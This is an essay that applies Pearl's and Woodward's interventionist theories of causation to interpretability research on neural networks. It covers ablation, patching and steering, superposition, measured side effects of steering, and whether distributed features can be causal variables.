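# Interventionist causation and the internals of neural networks

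## What interventionists mean by a cause, and how a neural network becomes a causal model

Interventionism is a family of theories of causation on which X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward developed its best-known versions, and researchers who study the internals of neural networks have adopted much of their vocabulary. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, from the numbers in earlier layers, using weights learned in training. The activations are stored in a computer's memory, so an engineer can change one while the network runs and see what happens to the output.

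Suppose that a language model books train tickets and reliably picks the cheapest. An engineer changes some of its activations, the model starts to pick the fastest train, and someone reports that the edit changed the model's goal from saving money to saving time. That may be right, but the bookings could look the same if the edit had garbled the model's information about fares, so that it still tries to pick the cheapest train but mistakes the fastest for the cheapest. They could also look the same if the edit had disturbed a late step between choosing a train and writing down its number. What must be true for "the edit changed the goal" to be a sound causal claim?

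### Structural causal models and the do-operator

Pearl starts from the structural causal model. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) describes this model as having two kinds of variables. Background variables stand for factors outside the model and come with a probability distribution. The model explains the other variables, each of which has its own function that computes its value from those of its direct causes (its "parents"). Drawing an arrow from every parent to its child gives the causal diagram.

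The textbook example is a barometer. Let Z be the air pressure, X the reading on the dial and Y the arrival of a storm. Low pressure brings both a low reading and a storm, and the dial has no influence on the weather. With U for the background factors, the model is:

Z := U_Z
X := f_X(Z, U_X)
Y := f_Y(Z, U_Y)

The sign ":=" is the assignment sign from programming languages and, unlike an ordinary equals sign, has causal content. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) explains that the left-hand side takes its value from the right-hand side, regardless of any numerical equality between them. Solving the second line for Z gives a correct formula for inferring the pressure from the dial. But that formula would be false as an assignment, because turning the needle does not change the pressure.

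A low barometer reading is evidence of a coming storm, so P(Y | X = low) is higher than P(Y), but forcing the needle down with a finger reveals nothing about the weather. Pearl represents this kind of intervention with the operator do(X = x), which replaces the equation for X with X = x and keeps every other equation as it was. In the diagram, this removes all arrows into X. The probability of Y given do(X = x) is the probability of Y in the altered model. In the barometer model, the equation for the storm contains Z but not X, so the intervention doesn't change it. Therefore P(Y | do(X = low)) = P(Y), even though the reading and the storm are correlated when the pressure sets the dial.

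Data from passive observation can leave this kind of question open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* shows this with two systems of linear equations, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose B := 2A + U and C := A + 3B + V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives C := 7A + (3U + V). This new equation and the first have the same solutions as the original pair, so they imply the same correlations among A, B and C. But under the original pair, an intervention that raises B by one raises C by three, while under the new pair it doesn't change C. For an interventionist, the system that correctly predicts the effects of interventions is the one that describes the causes.

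Much of Pearl's work is for researchers who cannot run the experiment, such as epidemiologists working from hospital records. His do-calculus has three rules for rewriting an expression that contains do(x) as one that can be estimated from observational data, whenever the causal diagram permits it. Researchers studying neural networks can usually skip that step, since they can intervene on the network directly and measure the result.

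### Woodward's four conditions

An older tradition tied causation to human action. In 1993 the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that A causes B when a free agent could use A as an effective means of getting B. But whether changing A is a good test of what A causes depends on the causal history of the change, not on whether a free agent makes it. Suppose an experimenter reads the air pressure and freely chooses to set a barometer's dial to match. The dial still correlates with storms without causing them, because its setting still depends on the pressure.

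Woodward's account spells that history out. Let I be the thing that changes X, for instance an experimenter's act or a flip of a coin. Then I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy labels M1 to M4:

- M1: I is the only cause of X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes.
- M2: I does not cause Y by any route that bypasses X.
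- M3: No cause of I affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- M4: I leaves the other causes of Y at the values they had, apart from those that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

The experimenter who looks at the pressure violates M3, because the pressure influences both her choice and the storm. The placebo effect violates M2. Suppose a doctor gives patients a drug with no power to heal, but the experience of being treated helps them recover. Patients who take the drug do better than those who don't, even if the doctor chooses freely or at random who gets it. But the doctor's act affects recovery through the patients' expectations, not through the drug. Medical trials deal with this by giving the comparison group a dummy pill, so that both groups have the same expectations.

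An edit to a network can go wrong in the same way as the placebo. If changing some activations alters which tickets a model buys by garbling its information about fares, the edit has changed the behaviour without acting through the goal, so the change isn't evidence of what the goal does.

Pearl and Woodward agree on most cases, but they define an intervention differently. Pearl defines an intervention on X as replacing the equation for X while leaving every other equation in the model unchanged. Woodward defines an intervention on X relative to a particular effect Y, and his conditions concern only the routes by which the intervention might reach Y. The same act can therefore be an intervention on X with respect to one outcome but not another. For example, giving patients a pill is a poor way to study the drug's influence on their mood, because the ritual of treatment also affects mood,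 but it may be a good way to study the drug's influence on the acidity of their urine.

Woodward's motive was partly to avoid circularity. The mechanisms that Pearl's intervention leaves intact include the one, if any, that leads from X to Y. Anyone who wants to use interventions to explain what it is for X to cause Y would then need to know about that link beforehand. M1 to M4 avoid this because they place conditions on other routes to Y but none on the route from X. They are still causal conditions, so they can't define causation in non-causal terms, and Woodward does not try to use them that way. He claims that knowledge of some causal relations, together with the result of an experiment, can establish a new one.

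The two accounts also measure effects differently. If Y := aX + U, Pearl's causal effect of setting X to x is the whole resulting distribution of Y, which mixes the contributions of X and U. The definition that fits most naturally with M1 to M4 takes the effect to be the difference between the value of Y when an intervention sets X to x and its value when an intervention sets X to x′, in the same background circumstances. For a linear equation this difference is a(x − x′). Because neural networks are heavily non-linear, the difference in them varies with the background circumstances, so any statement of an effect has to specify those circumstances.

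### Setting a value, and whether anything could set it

Pearl's surgery does not specify what would produce the new value. In a setting intervention, one simply overwrites the value and asks what follows. A possibility-constrained intervention must also be possible, in some stated sense, before it can support a causal claim.

The moon's gravitational pull presumably causes the tides. A setting intervention makes this claim easy to understand. We suppose that the pull is half as strong, without asking whether the moon has become lighter or moved away, and use Newton's theory to calculate the smaller tides. It is harder to find a process that would change the pull while satisfying M1 to M4. Another massive body could drag the moon outward, but it would also pull on the oceans, which violates M2. Perhaps every physically possible way of moving the moon has a similar flaw.

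Woodward keeps the constraint but loosens the sense of "possible". He holds that a change is possible in this sense if a well-supported theory describes it coherently and gives a definite answer about what would follow from it. Newtonian mechanics does this for the moon, so the causal claim still holds.

The constraint is weaker than it first sounds, but it still helps distinguish causes from effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* describe two quantities, M and B, where M causes B. One can also calculate backwards to find the value of M that goes with each "setting" of B, and a pure setting account gives no clear reason why this doesn't make B a cause of M. Under the constraint, B is not a cause of M because no possible intervention on B changes M, whereas some possible interventions on M change B.

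General relativity provides a harder example. Its field equations relate the distribution of matter and energy to the geometry of spacetime, and a physicist can "set" the distribution to various values and calculate the geometry. Arguably this relation is not causal, because specifying the distribution already requires the geometry, so no change to the distribution could satisfy M1 to M4 with respect to the geometry. A similar problem could arise for neural networks. Anyone can draw a diagram with a variable for the model's goal and imagine overwriting that variable, but nobody could perform this experiment if every coherent description of a change in the goal also involved a change in what the model takes its situation to be.

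### A network as a set of equations

A small feedforward network, in which information flows only from input to output, is already a structural causal model. With X for the input, H1 and H2 for the activations of two hidden layers and Y for the output:

H1 := f1(X)
H2 := f2(H1)
Y := f3(H2)

Here each H stands for a list of activations. One can also write a separate equation for every unit, as *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) does for a network with eight input units, twenty-four hidden units and two output units. Each hidden unit multiplies the previous layer's activations by its weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. Feeding the network an input also counts as an intervention, because it sets the values of the input variables.

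Large language models have the same form but more arrows, because their later layers take input directly from many earlier ones. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) treat a network's computation graph, the record of which numbers feed into which, as its full causal graph. When a model produces text one piece at a time, the graph repeats for each piece, and any random choice of the next piece can be included as a background variable.

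In most sciences, the equations of a causal model are conjectures about the world, but in a neural network they are the program itself. In that sense, as Geiger and colleagues point out, the low-level causal facts about a network are known from the start. However, these facts are about weights and activations, not fares or trains, let alone goals.

One way to look for such things is to read the activations. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover a property of the input from them, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. As with the barometer, success shows only a correlation, because a probe can succeed even if nothing later in the network uses the information it recovers. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A sensitive enough instrument might recover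 the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Researchers have to change a pattern of activations to find out what the network does with it.

Three kinds of intervention on a network are common, and each amounts to changing an equation in the causal model. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. Patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run. Steering adds a chosen vector, a list of numbers, to the activations while the network runs.

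The arithmetic is easy to follow in an invented network with one unit in each layer, where H1 := max(0, 2X), H2 := max(0, H1 − 1) and Y := 3 × H2. The inputs 1, 2 and 3 give outputs of 3, 9 and 15, and the average of H1 over these inputs is 4. The table shows what each operation on H1 does when the input is 3.

| Operation | New equation for H1 | Output Y | Normal output minus new output |
|---|---|---|---|
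| None | H1 := max(0, 2X) | 15 | 0 |
| Ablation to zero | H1 := 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Ablation to the average | H1 := 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Patching from the run on input 1 | H1 := 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Steering by +1 | H1 := max(0, 2X) + 1 | 18 | −3 |

The last column is what Mueller and colleagues call the indirect effect, the usual measure of a component's importance. For an input x and a component z, it compares some measure m of the output in a normal run, where z takes its natural value z1, with the same measure when an intervention sets z to another value z2:

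IE = m(x | z = z1) − m(x | do(z = z2))

For the same input, the effect of H1 is 15, 6 or 12, depending on the replacement value. These results are consistent because Woodward always measures an effect as a contrast between two stated values. But a statement that a component "matters this much" leaves out one of those values.

Patching from input 1 also gave the same output as running input 1 itself, because in this network the input affects the output only through H1. Real experiments patch one part of a layer at a time, to find out how much of the difference between two runs passes through that part. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher runs a language model on "The capital of France is", which it completes with "Paris", and stores all its activations. She then runs it on the same sentence about Germany and gets "Berlin". In a third run, again on the German sentence, she replaces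 one component's activations with the stored ones from the French run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that component carries information that helps to produce the answer. She repeats this for many components to map the ones that matter.

Ablation and patching, at least in their simplest forms, replace a variable's function with a constant, which Geiger and colleagues call a hard intervention. Steering instead builds a new function out of the old one, a type of operation they call an "interventional". Setting H1 to 4 and then to 2 leaves it at 2, whereas adding 1 and then 2 raises it by 3. Under steering, H1 still depends on the input, so the operation fails M1 as written. It can still be an intervention in the looser sense that it affects the output, if at all, only through H1. The dependence on the input also means that the same vector can have different effects on different inputs.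 In the little network, adding 1 to H1 raises the output by 3 when the input is 3 and does nothing when the input is 0.

Engineers also edit weights. Editing a weight replaces one function in the equations with another, say f2 with f2′, and the new function applies to every input until someone reverses the edit.

### From an exact edit to a claim about a goal

All of these operations are exact. An engineer can overwrite any activation in a network with any number, leave its neighbours as they were, and run the same input with and without the change. By contrast, a surgeon who removes brain tissue also severs fibres that run through it, and a central bank that raises interest rates also changes what people expect it to do next. Geiger and colleagues consider the precision possible in networks a great advantage over the study of weather, brains or economies, because experiments can test claims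 about a network's structure much more strictly.

An edit to a single activation meets the four conditions almost automatically. The line of code that overwrites H1 is the sole cause of its new value (M1). It writes nowhere else in memory, so it can affect the output only through H1 (M2), and on a fixed input everything that doesn't depend on H1 keeps its value (M4). M3 requires some care. An engineer who picks a steering vector to suit each prompt makes the same mistake as the experimenter who peeked at the pressure, because the prompt then influences both the edit and the answer. Using the same vector on every prompt, or choosing vectors at random, removes the problem.

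This does not settle the case of the ticket-buying model. The engineer's edit met the conditions for an intervention on certain activations with respect to the choice of train, but the report was about the goal, which is not a variable in the program. If the goal is in the network at all, it is some pattern across many activations or weights, and the conditions have to hold for that pattern. M2, for instance, requires that the edit did not affect the choice of train through the fares that the model registers. The engineer's exact control over single numbers does not guarantee this.

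Moving from a claim about the edit to a claim about the goal requires three assumptions. The first is that interventions are well defined, so that "changing the goal" refers to one specific change with a definite result, even though networks store features in overlapping directions. The second is modularity, which means that one equation of the causal model can change while all the others still hold. Philosophers dispute this requirement even for ordinary machines. The third is invariance, which means that the relation between goal and behaviour holds under a range of interventions and background conditions, including edits that push activations to values no ordinary input would produce.

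## When an intervention is well defined, and what superposition does to it

Causal models usually assume that the effects of setting a variable to a given value don't depend on how it was set. When this assumption fails, "changing X" can refer to several changes with different results, so the question of what X causes may have no single answer. The clearest cases come from medicine.

### Total cholesterol and obesity

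Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use the example of total cholesterol. It has two components: LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which helps to prevent it. They give these invented numbers:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

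Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when the new value of a variable leaves open the values of its underlying causes. Suppose a doctor brings a patient's total cholesterol to medium. The patient's risk is 0.1 if HDL is the high component and 0.8 if LDL is. The average risk in Spirtes and Scheines's hypothetical population is about 0.48, so "setting the total to medium" can describe either a treatment that protects people or one that harms them.

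Random assignment doesn't help, because a randomised trial of one drug would produce a single number, and the data wouldn't show that another drug with the same effect on the total would have produced a different one. Spirtes and Scheines consider it more informative to give both risks, to weight them by how likely each way of reaching the total is, or to answer "can't tell". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interventionists count "if X were set to x, Y would be y" as true only if every intervention that sets X to x, in the relevant circumstances, leads to y. No sentence of the form "if the total were medium, the risk would be r" meets that condition.

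In a variant of the example, the risk of heart disease is 0.3 for both ways of reaching a medium total, so the total has a definite effect on heart disease. It still has no definite effect on a second disease that depends only on HDL, because the risk of that disease is 0.2 or 0.9 depending on how the doctor reached the total. So a manipulation can be ambiguous for one outcome and not for another. The variant requires two risks to be exactly equal, and standard methods for inferring causes from data rely on the assumption that such coincidences do not occur.

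In 2008 the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman made a similar complaint about research on obesity and mortality. A person can reach the same body mass index by exercising or by eating less, and these may have different effects on lifespan. They concluded that the studies had not specified which intervention they were about, and that policy research might do better to study diet and exercise than obesity itself.

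Pearl (2018) replied in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* that the effect of obesity does not depend on how we change it. The operation do(obesity = x) changes nothing else directly, whereas diet and exercise have side effects of their own. Similarly, we can change the pressure of a gas only by changing its volume, temperature or amount, but we can still talk about the effect of tyre pressure on how bumpy a ride is.

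This reply works for obesity if excess fat harms health in roughly the same way however it came about, but it doesn't work for total cholesterol, because even a perfectly surgical change in the total must change HDL, LDL or both. Pearl allows for such cases. He notes that an instruction like "paint the wall red or blue" has a range of results, and that obesity should ideally be represented as a vector of many factors instead of one number.

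### A criterion, and three tests of it

Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* draws a general criterion from these cases. An intervention on X is well defined for studying its effect on Y if and only if it meets two requirements. First, the effect must be reasonably determinate under ideal interventions, which satisfy conditions like Woodward's and need only be conceivable. Second, researchers must be able to work out that effect, directly or indirectly, from the intervention they actually have. Dong offers this as a sketch because the tolerable amount of ambiguity depends on the study.

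The first requirement fails when X is heterogeneous. X may lump together components that act differently, as total cholesterol does, or the same value of X may act differently in different contexts. The requirement also fails when people disagree about what X is. Dong's example is race. Some people think race is biological, others that it is social, and some that it depends on ancestry by definition. So "changing someone's race" could mean changing their genes, their upbringing or their ancestors, and more data would not settle which.

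An intervention may violate the second requirement if it is fat-handed (Dong prefers "ham-handed"), meaning that it changes other causes of the outcome along with its target. Exercise is a fat-handed way to study obesity's effect on mortality if it also prolongs life by some route other than weight. Researchers can still learn from such an intervention if they know from other data how much exercise lowers mortality apart from its effect on weight and subtract that amount, or if they have measured an intermediate variable on the other route and adjust for it. Dong mainly objects that Hernán and Taubman never established whether the effect of obesity itself was indeterminate or only their instruments were fat-handed.

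Overwriting a single neuron's activation with 4 is a well-defined intervention, because it is one specific change and has one result on a fixed input. But people usually want to know about a property, such as "this text is in French", rather than a particular neuron, and in large language models, neurons that track only one such property seem to be rare.

A feature direction is more like total cholesterol. The activations at one layer form a vector, and a common way to measure how strongly a feature is present is to take the dot product of that vector with the feature's direction (multiply the matching entries and add up the results). Many vectors have the same dot product, because moving at right angles to the direction doesn't change it. "Set the feature to 1" is therefore as incomplete as "set the total to medium". Engineers usually complete it by convention, moving the activations only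 along the direction. That gives a specific edit, though it may still be fat-handed.

Suppose someone claims that making a language model more honest makes users trust it more. The model could become more honest by no longer asserting things it represents as false, or by volunteering its doubts more often. These changes might well have opposite effects on trust, in which case honesty is a heterogeneous cause. People also disagree about whether an honest speaker may leave out something important, and about whether a language model has beliefs that its statements could misreport. An ideal intervention on honesty would be a different operation under each of these views.

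Researchers can sidestep the dispute by choosing a vector, such as the average difference between activations on prompts that ask for honest answers and on prompts that ask for lies. Adding this vector is a well-defined treatment, but it may not be a treatment of honesty. Dong discusses a similar proposal about race by the philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi, who suggested that one could in principle assign race at random by engineering the genes of embryos and swapping embryos between mothers. Dong answers that such an experiment would assign genetic engineering and an upbringing, which may not amount to race. Likewise, experiments with the vector establish what the vector does, but a conclusion about honesty requires further argument.

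### How networks come to store overlapping features

Moving along one feature's direction can disturb other features, depending on the angles between the directions. A space with d dimensions has room for at most d directions at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies what small networks do when they have more features to store than dimensions.

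One of their networks had to compress five features of artificial data into two numbers and then recover the features. It ended with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

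Elhage and colleagues called this superposition. Its drawback is interference: when one feature is active, the features that overlap with it seem slightly active too. Interference does little harm if features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together and the ReLU can remove small false readings. High-dimensional spaces also have room for many features with little overlap, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Still, Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" how much of this would carry over to real networks.

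Later work partly answers that question. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found strong superposition in the four families of open language models they examined. They note that such models have to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, the pieces of text they read and write, in at most a few thousand dimensions. It is harder to show that abstract features, as opposed to tokens, are in superposition, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to several unrelated properties don't prove superposition, because they could have another cause.

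Another finding revises the 2022 picture. The early experiments mostly used features that occurred independently of each other, and so treated interference as noise. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of the words that occur together in passages of Wikipedia. The networks exploited the correlations between words. The direction for "December" overlapped with the direction for "Christmas", so the presence of one word helped the network recover the other. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle. The effect was strongest when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights, as the training of many language models does.

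### Three features in two dimensions

The simplest case of superposition is enough to show what overlap does to an intervention. Suppose that a network stores three features in two neurons, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

f1 = (1, 0)
f2 = (−0.5, 0.866)
f3 = (−0.5, −0.866)

Later parts of the network read each feature by taking the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction, then replace negative readouts with zero. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the other two, so adding f1 to the activations changes the three readouts by 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The table shows the results of this and some other edits in different starting states.

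| Active before the edit | Edit | Readouts before the cut-off | Readouts after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Add f1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Feature 2 | None | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Feature 2 | Add f1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Nothing | Subtract f1 | −1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Feature 1 | Set the first neuron to zero | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Feature 2 | Set the first neuron to zero | 0, 0.75, −0.75 | 0, 0.75, 0 |

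If nothing was active, adding f1 appears to affect only feature 1, because the cut-off hides the side effect. If feature 2 was active, the same edit halves its readout. Subtracting f1 when nothing is active makes features 2 and 3 appear active. Setting the first neuron to zero erases feature 1 but also cuts feature 2 from 1 to 0.75. A researcher who saw a behaviour weaken after this last edit might attribute the behaviour to feature 1 when it depended on feature 2.

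Suppose a researcher adds f1 to find out what feature 1 does, treating readout 1 as the cause. Of Woodward's conditions, M1 fails, as it does for all steering, and M3 holds if she chose the vector without looking at the input. M2 and M4 both hold if the outcome depends only on readout 1. If the outcome also depends on readout 2, and feature 2 was active, the edit reaches the outcome by a route that bypasses readout 1, which violates M2, and changes another cause of the outcome, which violates M4. Adding the same vector can therefore be a fat-handed intervention on some inputs but not on others.

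A different edit would not solve this. The three directions sum to zero, so the three readouts of any activation vector also sum to zero before the cut-off. Raising the first readout by 1 therefore lowers the other two by a total of 1. For example, adding (1, 0.577) leaves readout 2 unchanged but lowers readout 3 by 1. If an outcome depends on all three raw readouts, no edit can satisfy both M2 and M4 for readout 1.

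Whether weakening feature 2 counts as one of feature 1's effects depends on what X is. If an input really contained features 1 and 2, the activations would be f1 + f2, and the first two readouts would be 0.5 each, just as they are after the edit. So the weakening does seem to count if X is the amount of feature 1 that earlier layers write into the activations, because the change in readout 2 then lies on the path from X to the outcome, where Woodward's conditions allow it. It does not count if X is readout 1, the quantity to which later layers respond. "I turned up the feature" could describe an intervention on either variable, and the two interventions have different effects.

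### Editing directions, and having more room

Intervening on directions targets features more precisely than intervening on individual neurons, but it doesn't reduce the overlap between features. If feature 2 is active and someone sets the second neuron to zero, features 2 and 3 both have a readout of 0.25, and later layers have no information about which one was active. Removing the component of the activations along f2 erases feature 2 exactly, but it also reduces the readout of feature 1 or 3 to 0.75 when either is active by itself. Because f1 lies along the first neuron, removing the f1 component is the same operation as setting that neuron to zero. Choosing the right direction also presupposes that there is one correct set of directions to find.

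A better response is that real networks have far more than two dimensions. Two random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about √(1/m), which is about 0.016 when m is 4,096. Adding one feature at strength 1 would then shift the readout of another by about 0.016 instead of 0.5. Arranging the directions carefully can't improve on this much because, as Liu and colleagues note, the largest overlap between any two is at least about √(1/m) when there are many more directions than dimensions.

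However, small overlaps can add up. Suppose a later unit sums the readouts of k other features, each shifted by 1/64. If the shifts all have the same sign, 64 of them equal the intended change. If the signs are random, it takes about 4,096 to reach that size. In their small model, Liu and colleagues found that when superposition is strong, most of the error comes from such overlaps. The error falls in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, so doubling the width only halves it.

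Correlated features are probably the more serious problem, because their directions aren't random. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, a feature's readout is the sum of its own signal and a contribution from every other active feature, in proportion to how much their directions overlap. In the idealised case where a few underlying patterns account for all the variation in the data, a feature whose direction has squared length 0.4 gets 40% of its readout from itself and 60% from features that tend to occur with it. The overlaps are then large, and they are between the features a researcher would most like to keep separate. They are also often positive, so a cut-off at zero doesn't remove the interference, although a higher threshold might. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly warns that treating features as independent directions loses information when their arrangement has structure.

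In the ticket-buying model, cheap trains are presumably often slow, so the directions for "cheap" and "slow" may well overlap. An edit meant to weaken "cheap" could then also weaken "slow", changing the model's bookings for a reason the experimenter hadn't considered.

### Measuring the side effects

A third defence is that researchers can measure side effects and take them into account. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) did this on an unusually large scale in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They built steering vectors for 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and refusal, in three open models. For each vector that reliably changed its target behaviour, they steered at five strengths and had another language model score the output for all 67 behaviours on a four-point scale.

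Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007 points. A random vector in a high-dimensional network overlaps slightly with nearly everything, so if small chance overlaps were the main source of side effects, random vectors should cause them too. Chance overlaps are therefore probably not the main source, at least for behaviours coarse enough for a judge to score. The side effects were also highly structured, since a single pattern, which trades elaborate answers against terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variance.

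Similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, so overlap at the edited layer doesn't fully explain them either. It couldn't, because overlap is symmetric and many side effects are not. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. Without steering the model, Ong and colleagues could still predict in 68% to 78% of cases whether a large side effect would be an increase or a decrease.

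These vectors stand for broad behaviours, but finer features can also have inconsistent effects. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 features in each of four models and checked whether each feature changed the model's next-token scores in a consistent way across contexts. The features came from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The consistency measure is 1 if the changes always lie along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles to the average change. In later tests on fresh text, groups of features in GPT-2-small averaged between about 0.54 and 0.61, while groups in the larger Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B averaged about 0.2. The dictionaries also differed between models, so model size may not explain the gap. Either way, the features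 in the larger models look like heterogeneous causes in Dong's sense.

Duan also found some direct support for the superposition account. In GPT-2-small, features with more crowded directions disturbed more features in later layers, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Llama, though, the best predictor was how strongly a feature's direction acts directly on the output scores, not how crowded it was. Llama features that Duan's method predicted to be clean disturbed about a quarter fewer other features, per unit of effect, than those it predicted to be messy. So researchers can reduce side effects by choosing features carefully, though they can't yet eliminate them.

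Other measurements give similar results. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes experiments that steered features in a model that writes reports on medical images. The edits produced more unintended changes than intended ones, and about 35% of cases showed no visible change. Part of the excess may be an artefact, since replacing a vague report with a detailed one counted as a large unintended change. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), 515 of 990 off-target changes were harmful and 343 were beneficial. The harmful changes made up 84.3% of the total when each change was squared, so they tended to be larger as well as more common.

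Measurement catches a side effect only if researchers test inputs where it can appear and look for the behaviour it changes. In the three-feature network, testing the edit when nothing else was active would have revealed no side effect. Ong and colleagues used six kinds of prompt, from coding problems to borderline-harmful requests, to cover more inputs, but they could still look only for the behaviours on their list.

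The other limit is that a side effect can be hard to interpret. Suppose that steering towards thoroughness makes a model disclose more uncertainty. The vector may overlap with a separate feature for uncertainty, in which case the edit is fat-handed. Or a more thorough answer may naturally mention more doubts, in which case the disclosure is a genuine effect of thoroughness and should not be subtracted. The measured change would be the same in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to repeat the edit while a second edit holds the uncertainty readout fixed. But the second edit would also have to be clean, and in the three-feature network, holding readout 2 fixed while raising readout 1 moved the whole disturbance to readout 3.

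## Whether a distributed activation pattern can be a causal variable

Suppose an engineer strengthens one feature in a network without disturbing any other. She still has to change some activations, because a feature's strength depends entirely on the activations that make it up. But those activations also cause the output, and Woodward's conditions require an intervention to leave the output's other causes alone. It seems to follow that nobody can intervene on a feature.

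The same difficulty arises for every macro-variable, a variable whose value depends entirely on the values of many lower-level variables, as the temperature of a gas depends on the motion of its molecules. Philosophers say that a macro-variable "supervenes" on the lower-level variables because it can't change unless they do. Geiger and colleagues think features in neural networks are typically spread over many activations, so the difficulty, if real, affects most of what researchers would like to say about these networks.

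### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Michael Baumgartner turned this difficulty into a formal argument in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism* (2009). He was writing about minds and brains, but the argument applies to any macro-variable. Let F be the strength of a feature, A the activations that make it up and Y the train that the model books. There are three premises:

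1. F causes Y only if some possible intervention on F would change Y while every cause of Y that isn't on a path from F to Y keeps its value.
2. F supervenes on A, but F and A are distinct and neither causes the other.
3. A causes Y.

Premises 2 and 3 imply that A influences Y by a route that bypasses F. An intervention on F must therefore leave A at its old value (M4) and must not affect Y through A (M2). But F can't change unless A changes, so no such intervention is possible. Premise 1 then implies that F does not cause Y.

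Leaving A out of the causal diagram doesn't help, because Woodward's conditions cover all causes of Y, including any that the diagram omits. Baumgartner's *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* (2013) explains why they have to. In the earlier example, an experimenter reads the air pressure and sets a barometer's dial to match. If the conditions covered only the variables in the diagram, the dial would count as a cause of storms in a diagram that omitted air pressure.

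Older exclusion arguments, such as those of the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, assumed that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause and that effects rarely have two sufficient causes at once. Baumgartner needs neither assumption, only that A has some influence on Y. Interventionism can also accommodate duplicate causes. If two neurons can each make a third one fire, an experimenter can silence one and vary the other, but she can't do this with a feature and its own activations.

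In *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism* (2010), Baumgartner rejects the conclusion that macro-variables are powerless and infers that one of the premises is wrong. Either the definition of causation is too strict, or the macro-variable is not really distinct from what it supervenes on.

The second option is attractive for the feature readouts of the previous section. A readout is by definition a weighted sum of activations, just as total cholesterol is the sum of HDL and LDL, and Baumgartner accepts that components can't confound a test of their own total. A model's goal is a harder case, because people who say two networks with different weights have the same goal seem to mean something that no particular sum of activations defines.

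### Woodward's amendment and the idle macro-cause

Woodward first responded, in 2008, that a causal claim is ill-defined if the interventions it requires are logically or conceptually impossible. This blocks the argument, but as Baumgartner points out, it doesn't help someone who thinks claims about macro-causes are meaningful and often true.

In a later paper that circulated in 2011 and appeared in 2015, Woodward changed the conditions for an intervention. An intervention on X may now also change the lower-level variables on which X supervenes, and may affect Y through them. The experimenter doesn't have to hold fixed these variables or the ones that make up Y, but she must still control for every other cause of Y.

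This fits ordinary scientific practice. A researcher who tests whether a drug cures a disease doesn't try to give the drug while holding its chemistry fixed. Similarly, suppose a pigeon pecks at red things and nothing else. Nobody can stop a scarlet card from being red while keeping it scarlet, but that is no reason to deny that redness makes the pigeon peck.

In a network with superposition, the exemption must be read narrowly. The same two neurons can make up three features, so if everything those neurons do were exempt, an edit to feature 1 could disturb feature 2 and still count as clean. The exemption should cover the activations only as realisers of feature 1, and the experimenter must still control feature 2 as a separate cause. Read this way, the amendment blocks the exclusion argument against macro-variables, and fat-handed edits still do not count as clean.

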